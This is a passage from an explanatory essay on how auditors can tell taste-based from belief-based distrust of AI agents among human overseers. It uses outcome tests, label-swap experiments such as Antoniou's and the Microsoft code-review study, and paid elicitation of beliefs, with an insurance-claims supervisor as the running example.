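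*What Marginal Outcome Tests Can Tell Us About Racially Biased Decision-Making* (Hull, 2021) describes an ideal experiment that avoids comparing different judges. The researcher would get one judge to release slightly more defendants of each race in a randomly chosen set of cases and compare the results. A court could hardly do this, but a company could ask its supervisors to approve a few more low-value claims from each source in randomly chosen weeks.

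### Doing without random assignment

Many offices have no random assignment, or too few reviewers for it to help. Simoiu and colleagues developed a threshold test for such cases, which estimates the thresholds and the spread of risks together. They first showed why an auditor needs more assumptions. In an invented example, police search 71 percent of red drivers and 64 percent of blue drivers, and find contraband in 39 percent of the red searches and 44 percent of the blue. Those four figures fit officers who search red drivers above a 30 percent chance of contraband and blue drivers above 35 percent, which is discrimination against red drivers. They fit thresholds of 30 percent for red and 25 percent for blue equally well, if guilty and innocent drivers are easier to tell apart in the blue group.

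The threshold test assumes that the estimated chances in each group follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, each defined by its average and how closely the cases cluster around it. Each of these two values combines a component for the driver's race with one for the police department. A Bayesian model then finds the distributions and thresholds that best fit the search and success rates. Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina and found that inframarginality had made the ordinary outcome test misleading there.

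The method is weak when there are only two sources, a human and an agent, because it has more unknowns than figures to estimate them from. Ten teams of reviewers would supply 40 figures, an approval rate and a fault rate for each team and source, but the model would have 42 unknowns: 20 thresholds and 22 numbers for the distributions. Each extra team adds four figures and four unknowns, so the gap remains and prior assumptions have to fill it. With a third source, such as a second agent, the same ten teams would supply 60 figures for 54 unknowns. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) also notes that practitioners need considerable statistical knowledge to run the test properly.

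*A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2025) proposes a much simpler robust test, which combines the benchmark test with the ordinary outcome test and gives a conclusion only if the two agree. An auditor can conclude that a supervisor is stricter with agents only if the supervisor approves agent work less often and the approved agent work has fewer faults.

The test relies on the assumption that, as the estimated risk rises, the share of files that come from the agent either rises throughout or falls throughout. This means that one source's work is better across the whole range of risk. If the agent's work is better, a supervisor who is no stricter with agents than with people will approve at least as much of it as of a colleague's. If it is worse, the agent work she approves will fail at least as often as the colleague's. So if an auditor finds that a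 supervisor approves agent work less often, and that the agent work she approves also fails less often, the auditor can conclude that her threshold for agents is stricter.

Gaebler and Goel found that the assumption held approximately in data on lending, bail, police searches and law school admissions. In simulations based on those data, the robust test almost always gave either the right answer or none, while the ordinary outcome test often indicated discrimination against the group that was actually favoured. They also examined 2.8 million stops by 56 police agencies in California in 2022. The robust test indicated that 33 agencies discriminated against Black people in deciding whom to search, and 32 against Hispanic people. The ordinary test suggested that about a third of the agencies discriminated against white people, which Gaebler and Goel considered hard to reconcile with earlier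 research.

In the example of the prejudiced supervisor, the robust test would be inconclusive. She approves half of the agent's files and all of the colleague's, which suggests that she is stricter with the agent, but the agent's approved files fail more often, which suggests the opposite. An inconclusive result is still better than the ordinary test's wrong answer. According to Gaebler and Goel, the robust test often misses small or moderate differences in standards when one group is much better than the other, so it may miss much of the distrust of agents that are far better or worse than people.

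The test can also be wrong if one source is much easier to judge. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (Gaebler and Goel, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, describes a bank that approves anyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. It lends to 50 percent of one group, whose borrowers repay 62 percent of the time, and to 38 percent of a second group, whose borrowers repay 67 percent of the time. Both halves of the test indicate discrimination against the second group, but the bank applies the same standard to everyone, and the rates differ because it has clearer information about that group.

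This error could easily arise if risky files are harder to spot in an agent's work than in a person's. Suppose that every file from the agent appears to have a 5 percent chance of being faulty, while 90 percent of a human colleague's files appear to have a 1 percent chance and the rest a 30 percent chance. A supervisor who approves any file with a risk of up to 10 percent will approve all of the agent's files and 90 percent of the colleague's. Among the approved files, 5 percent of the agent's and 1 percent of the colleague's will be faulty. An auditor who compared these rates would wrongly conclude that she was stricter with the colleague.

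### Can one threshold describe an overseer?

Canay, Mogstad and Mountjoy (2020), in *On the Use of Outcome Tests for Detecting Bias in Decision Making*, raised a more basic objection: even perfect knowledge of the marginal decisions may not reveal bias. They pictured a bail judge who releases a defendant if the true risk of misconduct is no higher than

*c* + *λ* + *β*,

where *c* is the cost of keeping the defendant in jail, *λ* is the amount by which the judge underestimates the risk, and *β* is a taste for releasing that defendant. All three can vary with details that the researcher never sees, such as the defendant's manner in court. The judge then has many thresholds instead of one for each race.

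In the insurance office, the size of the claim can cause the same trouble. Suppose the risk of a fault rises by 1 percentage point for every 1,000 dollars claimed in the colleague's files, and by half a point in the agent's. Because large mistakes cost more, the supervisor tolerates a 12 percent risk, less 1 point for every 1,000 dollars claimed, whoever prepared the file. She approves the colleague's files up to 6,000 dollars, where risk and tolerance are both 6 percent, and the agent's up to 8,000 dollars, where both are 4 percent. At these limits, the agent's files have faults less often, so she appears prejudiced against the agent even though she applies the same rule to both. This happens even if the two sources handle the same mix of claims, which Canay and colleagues expected to surprise readers.

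Canay and colleagues show that the test becomes valid if each overseer has a fixed threshold for each source, a restriction called the extended Roy model. The threshold may also vary with details the researcher can observe, so an auditor with good records could compare claims of similar size. If the restriction holds, the additional defendants judges release as they become more lenient should be riskier, which researchers can check. In the 2020 version of their paper, they noted that the bail study's estimates did not show this pattern. The estimated misconduct rate of marginal defendants was roughly flat for Black defendants and perhaps falling for white ones, although the estimates were noisy.

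Arnold, Dobbie and Yang (2020), in *Comment on Canay, Mogstad, and Mountjoy (2020)*, replied that Canay and colleagues were using a different definition of bias. In the first version of their critique, Canay and colleagues called a judge biased only if the judge favoured white defendants at every combination of other characteristics. Under that definition, a judge who was harsh on poor Black defendants but fair to rich ones would not be biased, even if 99 percent of defendants were poor. Arnold and colleagues count a judge as biased if accurate statistical discrimination can't fully explain the judge's decisions at the margin. Canay and colleagues later added "local" bias, which covers a judge who is harsh only on some Black defendants.

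According to the reply, holding too much constant can also hide prejudice. A judge who dislikes Black defendants might be strict with everyone from a mostly Black neighbourhood, and a comparison within neighbourhoods would miss this. Similarly, a supervisor who dislikes machines might be strict with every file in a format that mostly the agent uses. An auditor who compared only files in the same format would miss the prejudice.

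Hull defended the test on different grounds, defining a judge as unbiased if the decisions could have come from accurate predictions and a single threshold, given some set of information that includes race. The researcher does not need to know what that information was, and a judge who overlooks useful facts but is otherwise fair will pass. Under this definition, a failed test is meaningful but doesn't reveal the judge's motive. The supervisor who worries about large claims would fail, and Hull's classification would even assign her a taste against agents, because her approvals fit accurate estimates with limits of 6 and 4 percent. Hull stresses that such labels describe how someone appears to behave, not necessarily what they intend.

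The objection therefore still holds for an auditor who wants to know what kind of distrust an overseer has. A failed test shows that the overseer does not apply one accurate standard to the result the auditor measured. If the company cares more about money lost than about the number of faulty files, measuring losses in dollars would remove some of these false alarms.

### When rejected decisions leave no result

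The auditor's data don't show whether a rejected payment would have been correct. This is known as the problem of selective labels. When a supervisor overrides the agent and pays 3,000 dollars instead of 4,000, the company sees only how the smaller payment turned out.

Outcome tests can work despite this gap because they need only the results of approved decisions. The gap matters more for judging whether the supervisor's beliefs are accurate, because that requires the agent's true fault rate. In the example of the prejudiced supervisor, the agent's files have an average risk of 7 percent, but the recorded fault rate is 5 percent because she rejected the riskier half. A supervisor who rejected all of the agent's work would leave no evidence about it.

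Randomly assigning files to supervisors helps here too, because a lenient supervisor approves some files that a strict one would have rejected, and the results of those files can then be observed. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, a study of bail judges who overrode an algorithm, used quasi-experimental methods to work around the same problem of missing results. A company can also pay independent investigators to examine a random sample of rejected files, preferably without telling them who prepared each one.

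Approved decisions may have missing results as well, because someone has to discover the faults. Suppose the company investigates every claim paid on the agent's recommendation and finds all the faults, but finds only half the faults in claims paid on the colleague's. If the true marginal fault rates were 5 percent for the agent and 10 percent for the colleague, both would be recorded as 5 percent, and the records would not show the double standard. The bail study raised a similar concern, quoted by Canay and colleagues, that the test will understate bias against Black defendants if police are more likely to rearrest those who commit new crimes than white defendants who do.

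Deb and Renou (2021) propose a test that doesn't require results. It compares several people who decide on the same cases with the same information. Suppose one supervisor approves a colleague's file that a second supervisor rejects. The first then tolerates more risk from the colleague than the second does. If the second approves an agent's file that the first rejects, at least one of them must have a standard that depends on the source. This follows only if both have the same beliefs about each file. If the first supervisor just thinks worse of the agent than the second does, their decisions could look the same.

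### Taste or mistaken belief

Outcome tests face the same ambiguity. Lena and Omar, the two supervisors from the earlier model, can illustrate this with new numbers. Lena estimates every risk correctly but dislikes machines deciding claims, so she approves the agent's files only up to a 5 percent risk and the colleague's up to 10 percent. Omar approves any file whose risk he puts at 10 percent or less, but he believes each agent file is twice as risky as it is. He therefore approves an agent file with a true risk of 5 percent, which he sees as 10, and rejects one with a true risk of 9 percent, which he sees as 18. Lena and Omar approve the same files, and their marginal decisions have the same fault rates. Gaebler and Goel make the same point about a bank that applies one threshold to everyone but consistently underestimates one group's chance of repaying.

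Hull found one case in which results alone can expose mistaken beliefs. An overseer who ranks files accurately should approve riskier files as she becomes more lenient. Suppose a supervisor raises her approval rate for the agent from 50 to 60 percent, and 8 percent of the added files are faulty. She then raises it to 70 percent, and only 4 percent of the next batch are faulty. She must be misjudging which files are risky, or pursuing some aim other than avoiding faults. This check wouldn't catch Omar, because doubling every risk leaves the files in the same order.

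Passing the test doesn't prove equal treatment either. Hull cites a study of Texas traffic stops by Feigenberg and Miller, which found equal marginal results even though troopers searched minority drivers more. The troopers seemed to choose drivers largely at random, given what the records showed, so their marginal searches were no different from their average ones. A supervisor who rejected at random 40 percent of an agent's files and 10 percent of an equally reliable colleague's would also pass.

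To tell Lena from Omar, an auditor has to ask them how risky they think the borderline files are. For the agent's borderline files, Lena would say 5 percent and Omar would say 10 percent. Asking only about the agent's overall fault rate isn't enough, because an overseer may know the average and still misjudge individual files.

The table below shows how to combine such answers with the results of borderline decisions. It assumes that the stakes are equal for both sources, that overseers judge human work correctly and do not reject files at random, and that the auditor has measured the marginal fault rates well.

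| Borderline agent decisions, compared with borderline human ones | Overseer's estimates of the agent's risk | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Fail equally often, but the overseer rejects more agent work | Correct | Accurate statistical distrust |
| Fail less often | Correct | Taste-based distrust |
| Fail less often | Too high, by enough to explain the difference | Inaccurate statistical distrust |
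| Fail less often | Too high, but by too little to explain the difference | Both inaccurate statistical and taste-based distrust |
| Fail equally often | Too high | Mistaken belief, offset by a taste for the agent's work |

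## Experiments that change only the label

An outcome test needs many real decisions and a record of how they turned out. An experimenter can look for distrust more directly by showing people identical work and changing only the name of its source. The insurance company could copy one file about a burst pipe, put the colleague's name on half the copies and the agent's on the rest, and assign them to supervisors at random. If the supervisors approve the colleague's copies more often than chance would explain, the label must be the reason. Field records can't isolate the label's effect in this way. Coding agents that are openly identified on software projects, for example, submit different code from people, so a lower acceptance rate may reflect the code.

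The design detects distrust but doesn't show whether it comes from belief or taste, because the source's name can trigger either. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes a source label as supplying a category but no evidence about the item itself. A supervisor who marks down the agent's copy may be applying a correct belief about the agent's usual work. That belief misleads here only because the experimenter made the copies identical, which the supervisor doesn't know. A penalty on identical work therefore doesn't prove prejudice, or even a mistaken belief.

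As Antoniou's model suggests, experimenters can partly separate statistical from taste-based distrust by varying both the label and how easily people can see the quality of the work, but few label experiments do this.

Most of these experiments also use work from a single source, so they can't show whether people are right to care about the label. An experiment on relationship advice, *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), varied the real author as well as the stated one. Participants rated the AI's advice higher overall, whichever label it carried. But about 31 percent failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have missed the label.

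### Economists and chatbots

Antoniou tried to vary how visible the quality of an answer was. In an online experiment in March 2025, 349 people in the UK each judged whether five answers to multiple-choice economics questions were correct. Three were right and two were wrong. Participants received £1.50 for taking part and £0.50 for each correct verdict.

Some participants read that the answers came from academic economists at European universities, and others read that they came from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A control group got no information about the source. Everyone with the same set of questions saw the same answers, which Antoniou had selected from real responses by economists and chatbots.

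About half of the participants got "objective" questions, such as what happens to the price of apples after a 24 percent tax. The rest got "subjective" ones, such as whether a rent freeze will ease a housing crisis. Antoniou expected quality to be harder to judge on the subjective questions, so an aversion based on belief should be larger there, while one based on taste should be the same on both.

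The outcome was "net votes", the number of answers a participant judged correct minus the number judged incorrect. Changing one verdict moves this count by two, so a difference of one net vote equals 10 percentage points in the share of answers approved. The table gives the results in percentage points, with approximate intervals calculated from Antoniou's standard errors.

| Questions | Effect of human label, in net votes | *p* | Effect on approval rate, in points | Approximate 95% interval, in points |
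|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | +0.263 | 0.418 | +2.6 | −4 to +9 |
| Objective | −0.123 | 0.746 | −1.2 | −9 to +6 |
| Subjective minus objective | +0.387 | 0.440 | +3.9 | −6 to +14 |

Antoniou found no evidence of algorithm aversion, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate amount of it. Antoniou calculated that it had about a 52 percent chance of detecting a standardised difference of 0.342 on the subjective questions, equivalent to 6 or 7 points in the approval rate. It had about the same chance of detecting a small-to-moderate difference between the two kinds of question.

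Antoniou also concluded that the two labels were equivalent on the objective questions. The test treated any difference smaller than 1.5 net votes, or 15 points in the approval rate, as negligible. Few companies would consider a 14-point gap negligible if their supervisors approved 60 percent of a colleague's files and 46 percent of identical files from an agent.

Even a clear difference between the subjective and objective questions would have been hard to attribute to belief, because Antoniou didn't measure how sure participants felt. Participants judged about 3.5 of the five subjective answers correctly but only 2.3 of the five objective ones, where guessing would have averaged 2.5. The objective questions evidently weren't easier to judge, though participants may still have felt surer about them.

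Many participants also failed to take in the label. When Antoniou asked at the end who had provided the answers, 58 of the 272 people who had seen a label didn't give the right source. The sample sizes in Antoniou's tables imply that 55 of those 58 were in the group shown the human label, which is 40 percent of that group. Some of them may have assumed they were judging a machine all along. Leaving out all 58 hardly changed the estimates, but it left only 81 people with a human label for comparison.

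The control group, which saw no label, provides some evidence that the labels had an effect. On objective questions, approval rates were about 10 points higher with the economist label and 12 points higher with the chatbot label than in the control group. Participants may have taken a chatbot's name as a recommendation.

### Could belief and taste have cancelled out?

A participant might think that chatbots know more economics than economists do and still dislike siding with a machine. Antoniou didn't pay participants to estimate how often each source was right, so nobody can check whether such beliefs and dislikes offset each other. In unpaid questions about trust, people who said they trusted algorithms more gave the chatbots' answers more net votes, about 0.6 for each step on a five-step scale. A second measure of trust had no clear relationship with net votes.

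Antoniou also looked for offsetting motives using the two questions on which more than 70 percent of participants had judged the answer correct. If the right verdict was obvious, beliefs about the source should have mattered little, and any remaining gap between the labels would reflect taste. The human label changed net votes by only −0.10 on these questions (*p* = 0.60). But people can agree on an answer without finding it obvious, and the equivalence test for these two questions allowed a difference of 25 points in the approval rate. The result therefore makes a large taste effect less likely but doesn't rule out a modest one.

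Payment for accuracy also matters here. Someone who is 80 percent sure that a chatbot's answer is right loses 30 pence on average by rejecting it, because the expected payment falls from 40 pence to 10. Someone who has no idea whether the answer is right loses nothing on average. Many participants did no better than guessing, so they could probably have acted on a dislike of machines at little cost, and the lack of a visible penalty against machines is weak evidence that few of them strongly disliked machines.

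However, that dislike might concern putting an AI in charge, which participants don't do when they judge a chatbot's answer about economics correct. A supervisor who approves the agent's file lets its decision take effect.

### Code reviewers who use AI themselves

The participants in Antoniou's experiment were members of the public. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review*, studied people who check others' work as part of their job. In October and November 2025, 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed the same four pieces of code. Three of the pieces contained two or four planted bugs. A sentence in the author's note stated whether AI had helped generate the code. The page also gave the author's rank, either the most junior level of engineer or the much more senior "principal". The researchers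 randomly varied the author and AI statement shown with each piece of code.

The AI statement changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.034 standard deviations, with a 95 percent interval from −0.130 to +0.061. It had no detectable effect on ratings of the code either. The competence estimate is much more precise than Antoniou's, and it rules out a penalty as large as the one Gai and colleagues reported at a large Chinese technology company, which was about 0.28 standard deviations. In the Chinese study, the penalty came from reviewers who hadn't adopted AI themselves. At Microsoft, almost 98 percent of participants used AI to write code at least occasionally.

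Butler and colleagues conclude that the penalty may fade as AI use becomes normal. That is plausible, but a comparison between two companies can't establish it, and people who adopt AI early may have had a higher opinion of it from the start. The comparison also wouldn't show which kind of distrust had faded. Engineers who use AI every day might have corrected a false belief about its code, or stopped minding that AI wrote it.

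The researchers didn't check whether each participant had noticed the AI statement. Some clearly had, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled reviews mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the others. The author's rank did affect the ratings. Participants rated senior authors 0.178 standard deviations more competent and their code 0.148 better, although the code was the same. So labels could influence these engineers, but the rank appeared in a header with the author's name and photograph, where it was probably harder to miss than the AI statement, which was a sentence in a note.

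Butler and colleagues call the effect of rank a bias. The effect could be accurate statistical discrimination if principal engineers usually write better code and reviewers rely on that when they can't examine every line.

The Microsoft experiment also concerned a person who used AI as a tool and remained responsible for the result. An overseer of an autonomous agent has no such person to hold responsible. Butler and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues, from before the current generation of language models, in which the supposed author was a fully autonomous machine. Software engineers rejected patches labeled as machine-written more often than patches labeled as human-written. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that autonomy caused the different results, but they are a reason not to apply the Microsoft result to agents without a new test.

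### Agreement with the overseer

People may also react to whether a decision matches their own. In *Comparing discriminatory behavior against AI and humans*, Zhuang, Deschrijver and colleagues (2025) asked 500 people in the United States to guess whether a cloud of dots contained more or fewer dots than a given number. The cloud always contained exactly that number, so neither guess was right. Participants then divided points, supposedly worth money, according to how another agent had guessed. The agent was fictional, and the researchers told about half of the participants that it was a human and the rest that it was an AI.

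Participants gave more points for a guess that matched their own. The researchers measured this favouritism on a scale from −12 to 12, with zero meaning that agreement made no difference. In the AI group, the three versions of the measure averaged between 1.3 and 3.5. The estimated difference between the human and AI groups was only 0.047, with an interval from −0.52 to 0.606, although the researchers had predicted that people would be harsher towards an AI that disagreed with them.

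This experiment tests whether people punish disagreement more when it comes from an AI, not whether they like AI less overall. Its measure compares what people gave an agent for agreeing with what they gave the same agent for disagreeing, so someone who gave an AI fewer points in both cases could have the same score as someone who was generous to a human in both. The story was also artificial, since Zhuang and colleagues never explained what an AI would do with money, and participants had nothing of their own at stake.

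Still, the finding suggests another way to misread an overseer's record. Suppose a supervisor overrides any recommendation that differs from her own first impression, whoever made it. If the agent differs from her in 30 files out of 100 and a human colleague in 10, she will override the agent three times as often, even though she doesn't care that it is a machine. An experimenter could rule this out by presenting the same recommendation sometimes as the agent's and sometimes as the colleague's.

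### Literary passages

The label can make a clear difference when people judge literary texts. In *The Human-Authorship Halo*, Haverals and Martin (2026) took 30 passages from an English translation of Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one dull incident on a bus in 99 styles. They had the language model GPT-4 write its own version of each passage and asked 556 people which of the two texts better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or Cockney dialect.

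In Haverals and Martin's experiment, participants who saw no labels chose the AI's text 55.3 percent of the time. With correct labels the figure was 47.8 percent, and with swapped labels it was 61.5 percent. The texts were the same, so only the labels can explain the 13.7-point difference between the two labelled groups. People who saw labels also decided faster, in about 90 seconds instead of 116, so they may have relied on the labels in place of some of the reading. When 13 language models did the same task, the shift was 34.3 points, so having an AI do the first review may not remove the label's influence.

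The human label named Queneau and his translator, while the other label read "AI-generated, written by GPT-4". People may therefore have deferred to a published author, much as the engineers at Microsoft deferred to rank. Haverals and Martin repeated the test with plainer labels and found a similar shift, but only with language models as judges. Nobody knows how much of the human participants' 13.7-point shift would remain with an unknown human author.

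### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement may be statistical noise. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels, the AI's text gained a human label and Queneau's text lost one, so the 13.7-point difference combines two changes. Compared with no labels, each change alone made a difference of about 7 points. An effect of that size would fall within Antoniou's interval for subjective questions, which reaches 9.

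Pay may also explain the difference. Antoniou paid for correct verdicts, whereas Haverals and Martin paid everyone a flat 4.50 dollars, so their participants lost nothing by favouring the human label. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, measured both unpaid opinions and willingness to give up money or time in the same people. They had 654 Americans read the first part of a short story by GPT-4, attributed either to the novelist Jason Brown or to ChatGPT. The AI label lowered ratings by 0.28 standard deviations. But when participants stated how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up to read the ending, in a procedure that rewarded honest answers, the two groups differed by only 0.2 cents. They also differed little in how long they were willing to work to read it.

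This comes close to Becker's measure of taste, the price someone will pay to satisfy a preference. Even the 37 percent of participants who said they would pay more for human writing did not do so. Abel and Johnson can't rule out a small effect, and curiosity about how a story ends is different from an opinion of its quality. But their result is a reason not to assume that people will act on the low ratings they give.

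Not paying people for accuracy doesn't reliably produce a penalty, though. The Microsoft engineers weren't paid for it either. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) also paid its 254 readers a flat fee and found no reliable effect of the label on their ratings of very short stories. The human label raised the average rating from 4.52 to 4.72 on a seven-point scale, and the sample was too small to rule out an effect like Abel and Johnson's. The label did strongly affect how much effort readers thought a story had taken, and they guessed 148 minutes for a human and 6 for an AI for the same story. Readers with a low opinion of AI were also less willing to recommend a story with an AI label, while readers with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. An average effect near zero can therefore hide distrust among some overseers.

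The kind of task probably matters more than pay. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 preregistered experiments with 27,491 participants, who consistently rated creative writing lower when they believed an AI had written it or helped to. The average drop was 6.2 percent, according to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*. Perceived authenticity statistically accounted for the effect. For many readers, who wrote a poem is part of what makes it good, so the label changes what they are judging, whereas an insurance payment is correct or incorrect regardless of who calculated it.

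One of Queneau's exercises avoids the letter *e*, a rule that readers can check. GPT-4's attempt broke it nine times. When the labels were correct, 12 of 31 people chose the AI's text, compared with 6 of 33 when it was falsely labeled as human. The false label did not visibly make people more likely to choose the faulty text, but the numbers are too small to show that it made them less likely to.

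Whether people think they are seeing both human and AI work may matter too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that an AI label on identical Airbnb profiles lowered trust only when participants believed they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. Each of Antoniou's participants saw answers from only one source, while Haverals and Martin showed both labels side by side. An overseer who handles files from colleagues and agents on the same morning also sees a mixture, but so did the Microsoft engineers, who showed no penalty.

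If the label's effect depends on the kind of task, supervisors should care least about the label when they can check a payment against a plumber's bill. Either belief or taste could produce that pattern, since a dislike of machines may also vary with the task. To distinguish belief from taste, an experimenter would have to ask the supervisors how often they expect each source to be right, and pay them for accurate answers.

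## Experiments that measure what overseers believe

A supervisor who says the agent gets 10 claims in 100 wrong may believe it, or she may be guessing or defending her earlier decisions to reject files. Economists try to get honest answers by paying people more the closer their estimates are to the truth.

In the insurance office, the company would first collect files that independent investigators have already checked, so that it can score the supervisor's estimates. It would show her each file, tell her who prepared it, and ask how likely the file is to be correct, from 0 to 100 percent. It would pay her by a scoring rule, a formula that compares her estimate with the investigators' verdict. After enough files from both sources, the company would know how much worse she thinks the agent's work is, and whether she is right.

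### Paying for an honest number

A common formula is the quadratic rule:

payment = 1 − (outcome − report)²

The outcome is 1 if the file is correct and 0 if it is faulty, and the report is the supervisor's estimate as a fraction. Suppose the payment is in dollars and she believes a file is 70 percent likely to be correct. If she reports 70 percent, she gets 0.91 dollars for a correct file and 0.51 for a faulty one, so she expects

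0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79.

If she reports 50 percent, she gets $0.75 whatever happens. If she reports 100 percent, she gets either a dollar or nothing, which averages $0.70. In general, someone who believes *p* and reports *r* expects 1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*r* − *p*)² dollars. Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when she reports what she believes.

The formula also makes small lies cheap. Misstating an estimate by 10 points costs one cent on average, and misstating it by 20 points costs four. A supervisor who enjoys disparaging the machine can afford to understate her estimate, and an auditor would then record her dislike as a belief.

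Caution about money can also distort answers. Lena, from the earlier example, knows that the agent's borderline files carry a 5 percent risk of a fault but dislikes approving them. If she reports 5 percent, she earns almost a full dollar when the file is sound and only 10 cents when it is faulty. Reporting a higher risk would earn her more when the file is faulty, in exchange for less when it is sound. If her satisfaction from money grew with its square root, a standard way to represent mild risk aversion, she would do best to report about 10.5 percent. An auditor might then mistake her for Omar, who believes the risk is 10 percent. The same caution would raise the risk she reports for the colleague's borderline files from 10 percent to about 17, so an auditor should always ask about both sources.

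A variant called the binarized scoring rule avoids this problem by keeping the prize fixed and letting accuracy change only the chance of winning it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues used it with radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Some of the radiologists could win 120 dollars if a random draw exceeded their average squared error. On a single case, a radiologist with a belief of 70 percent would win 79 percent of the time by reporting it honestly and 75 percent of the time by reporting 50 percent. Both cautious and risk-seeking people prefer the better chance, so both should answer honestly.

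But few people can follow such a scheme, and those who can't may answer carelessly or try to game it. Agarwal and colleagues told the radiologists that giving their best estimates would maximise their expected payment, and linked to the mathematics for anyone who wanted it.

Paying for accurate answers is least useful with people who adjust their beliefs to fit what they have already done. Payment gives a supervisor a reason not to lie to the auditor, but if she has persuaded herself that the agent is careless, she will give the same answer with or without the money.

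### Measure, compare, correct

Bohren and colleagues studied how people judge other people, but their experiment can serve as a template for studying overseers. First, 589 online workers from the United States and India answered 50 multiple-choice maths questions. Then another 577 participants, acting as employers, each viewed 20 workers' profiles and stated the highest wage they would pay each worker. The profiles gave age, gender and nationality, along with details such as a favourite colour.

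The computer then picked one of these workers and drew a random price. If the employer's offer was above the price, the employer hired the worker at that price and received one cent for every question the worker had answered correctly. The offer had no effect on the price, so employers had no reason to offer less than the worker's expected value. An employer who expected 35 correct answers and had no other motive should have offered 35 cents.

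Next, the employers estimated each group's average score. Bohren and colleagues then told them the true averages and had them make offers for ten more workers.

| | Indian workers compared with American | Men compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in wage offers, in cents | +2.14 | +1.05 |
| True gap in scores | −0.65 | +3.32 |
| Believed gap in scores | +2.72 | +1.89 |
| Apparent taste, assuming correct beliefs | +2.79 | −2.27 |
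| Apparent taste, using measured beliefs | −0.58 | −0.84 |
| Gap in wage offers after correction | +1.07 | +1.69 |

Employers offered Indian workers more than Americans, although the Americans had scored slightly higher. The employers believed that Indians had scored 2.72 points higher, which more than explains the gap in pay. A researcher who assumed that employers knew the true scores would have concluded instead that they had a taste for Indian workers worth 2.79 cents. After accounting for beliefs, the small remainder favors Americans, but it shouldn't count for much, because employers also offered tea drinkers 0.52 cents more than coffee drinkers, and few people can have strong feelings about which of the two a worker drinks.

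After employers learned the true averages, the nationality gap halved, or fell by about four fifths in an estimate that compared each employer's offers only with that employer's other offers. Bohren and colleagues concluded that mistaken beliefs had caused most of the original gap. But Indian workers still got higher offers, even though the measured beliefs had implied a slight taste against them. The employers may not have fully accepted the figures, but the researchers didn't ask for their beliefs again to check.

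Employers had underestimated how far women's scores fell below men's. When they learned the true difference, the estimated pay gap grew from 1.05 to 1.69 cents, although that increase is statistically uncertain. A company that publishes its agent's true fault rate could likewise make its supervisors stricter if they had underestimated that rate.

The experiment also helps show how far to trust stated beliefs. Bohren and colleagues had told the employers that the average worker scored 36.95, but the employers estimated 34.04 for men and 32.14 for women, and the two groups can't both be below the overall average. The researchers suggest that the employers guessed low because they were risk averse, since overestimating a worker could lose them money. The gaps between groups may still be informative if employers lowered all their estimates by similar amounts. To check for false reports, the researchers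 offered a random half of the employers large rewards for accurate estimates, and their answers were nearly the same as everyone else's.

### A taste for human deciders

Beliefs about a machine's performance may not fully explain distrust when a decision affects a third person. In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) studied whether people would let a machine do a task that determined how much money someone else received. They also measured participants' trust in the machine and how useful participants thought it was. For such a task, perceived usefulness depends largely on how many errors people expect. Participants were reluctant to delegate to the machine, and impartial observers were rather critical of those who did. Neither trust nor perceived usefulness explained the reluctance, so Gogoll and Uhl concluded that people are averse to machines as such in moral matters.

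That is close to the definition of taste-based distrust, but Gogoll and Uhl reached it by ruling out other explanations. The observers in their study suggest another explanation, that people who expect criticism for using a machine may avoid it to protect their reputation. *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), a later paper they co-wrote, acknowledges that the 2018 study couldn't determine the exact causes.

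The aversion may not be general either. In two later experiments with 5,639 participants, people making a real donation decision delegated it more often when the delegate was an AI than when it was another person. They also adjusted their beliefs about the AI's ability in ways that justified delegating. Self-serving beliefs can therefore favour an AI as well as count against it.

Another way to look for taste-based distrust is to measure what people would pay to keep control. Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2024), in *Measuring Preferences for Algorithms*, gave participants a menu of choices between relying on their own assessment and ceding control to an algorithm, with different amounts of money attached to ceding control. The amount at which someone switches shows how much they value keeping the decision.

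Suppose a supervisor earns a dollar for each correct decision and is right 70 percent of the time, while the agent is right 80 percent of the time. If she knew this and didn't mind who decided, she would pay up to 10 cents to hand a decision over. Instead she demands 15 cents to do it, a difference of 25 cents. If paid estimates show that she thinks the agent is right only 60 percent of the time, her mistaken belief accounts for 20 cents of the difference, because she expects to lose an average of 10 cents by handing a decision over when she would actually gain 10. The other 5 cents is what she would give up to keep the decision for herself.

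Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf ran their experiment both with and without information about the algorithm's performance. The information made participants more willing to rely on the algorithm when giving up control cost more than keeping it, but they still used it less than they should have. The remaining underuse may come from taste-based distrust, doubt that the figures applied to the next decision, or a general desire for agency. A company could check for a general desire for agency by offering its supervisors the same menu with a colleague in place of the agent.

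Pride in one's own judgment doesn't affect a choice between a machine and another person. In *Algorithm aversion in delegated investing*, Germann and Merkle (2022) had young adults tie their pay to either a human fund manager or an investment algorithm. Participants cared about returns and had no strong preference about who earned them. After seeing errors, they lost confidence in the algorithm no faster than in the manager. This result doesn't contradict Gogoll and Uhl's, because participants had their own money at stake, whereas a supervisor decides about other people's.

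### How beliefs about AI go wrong

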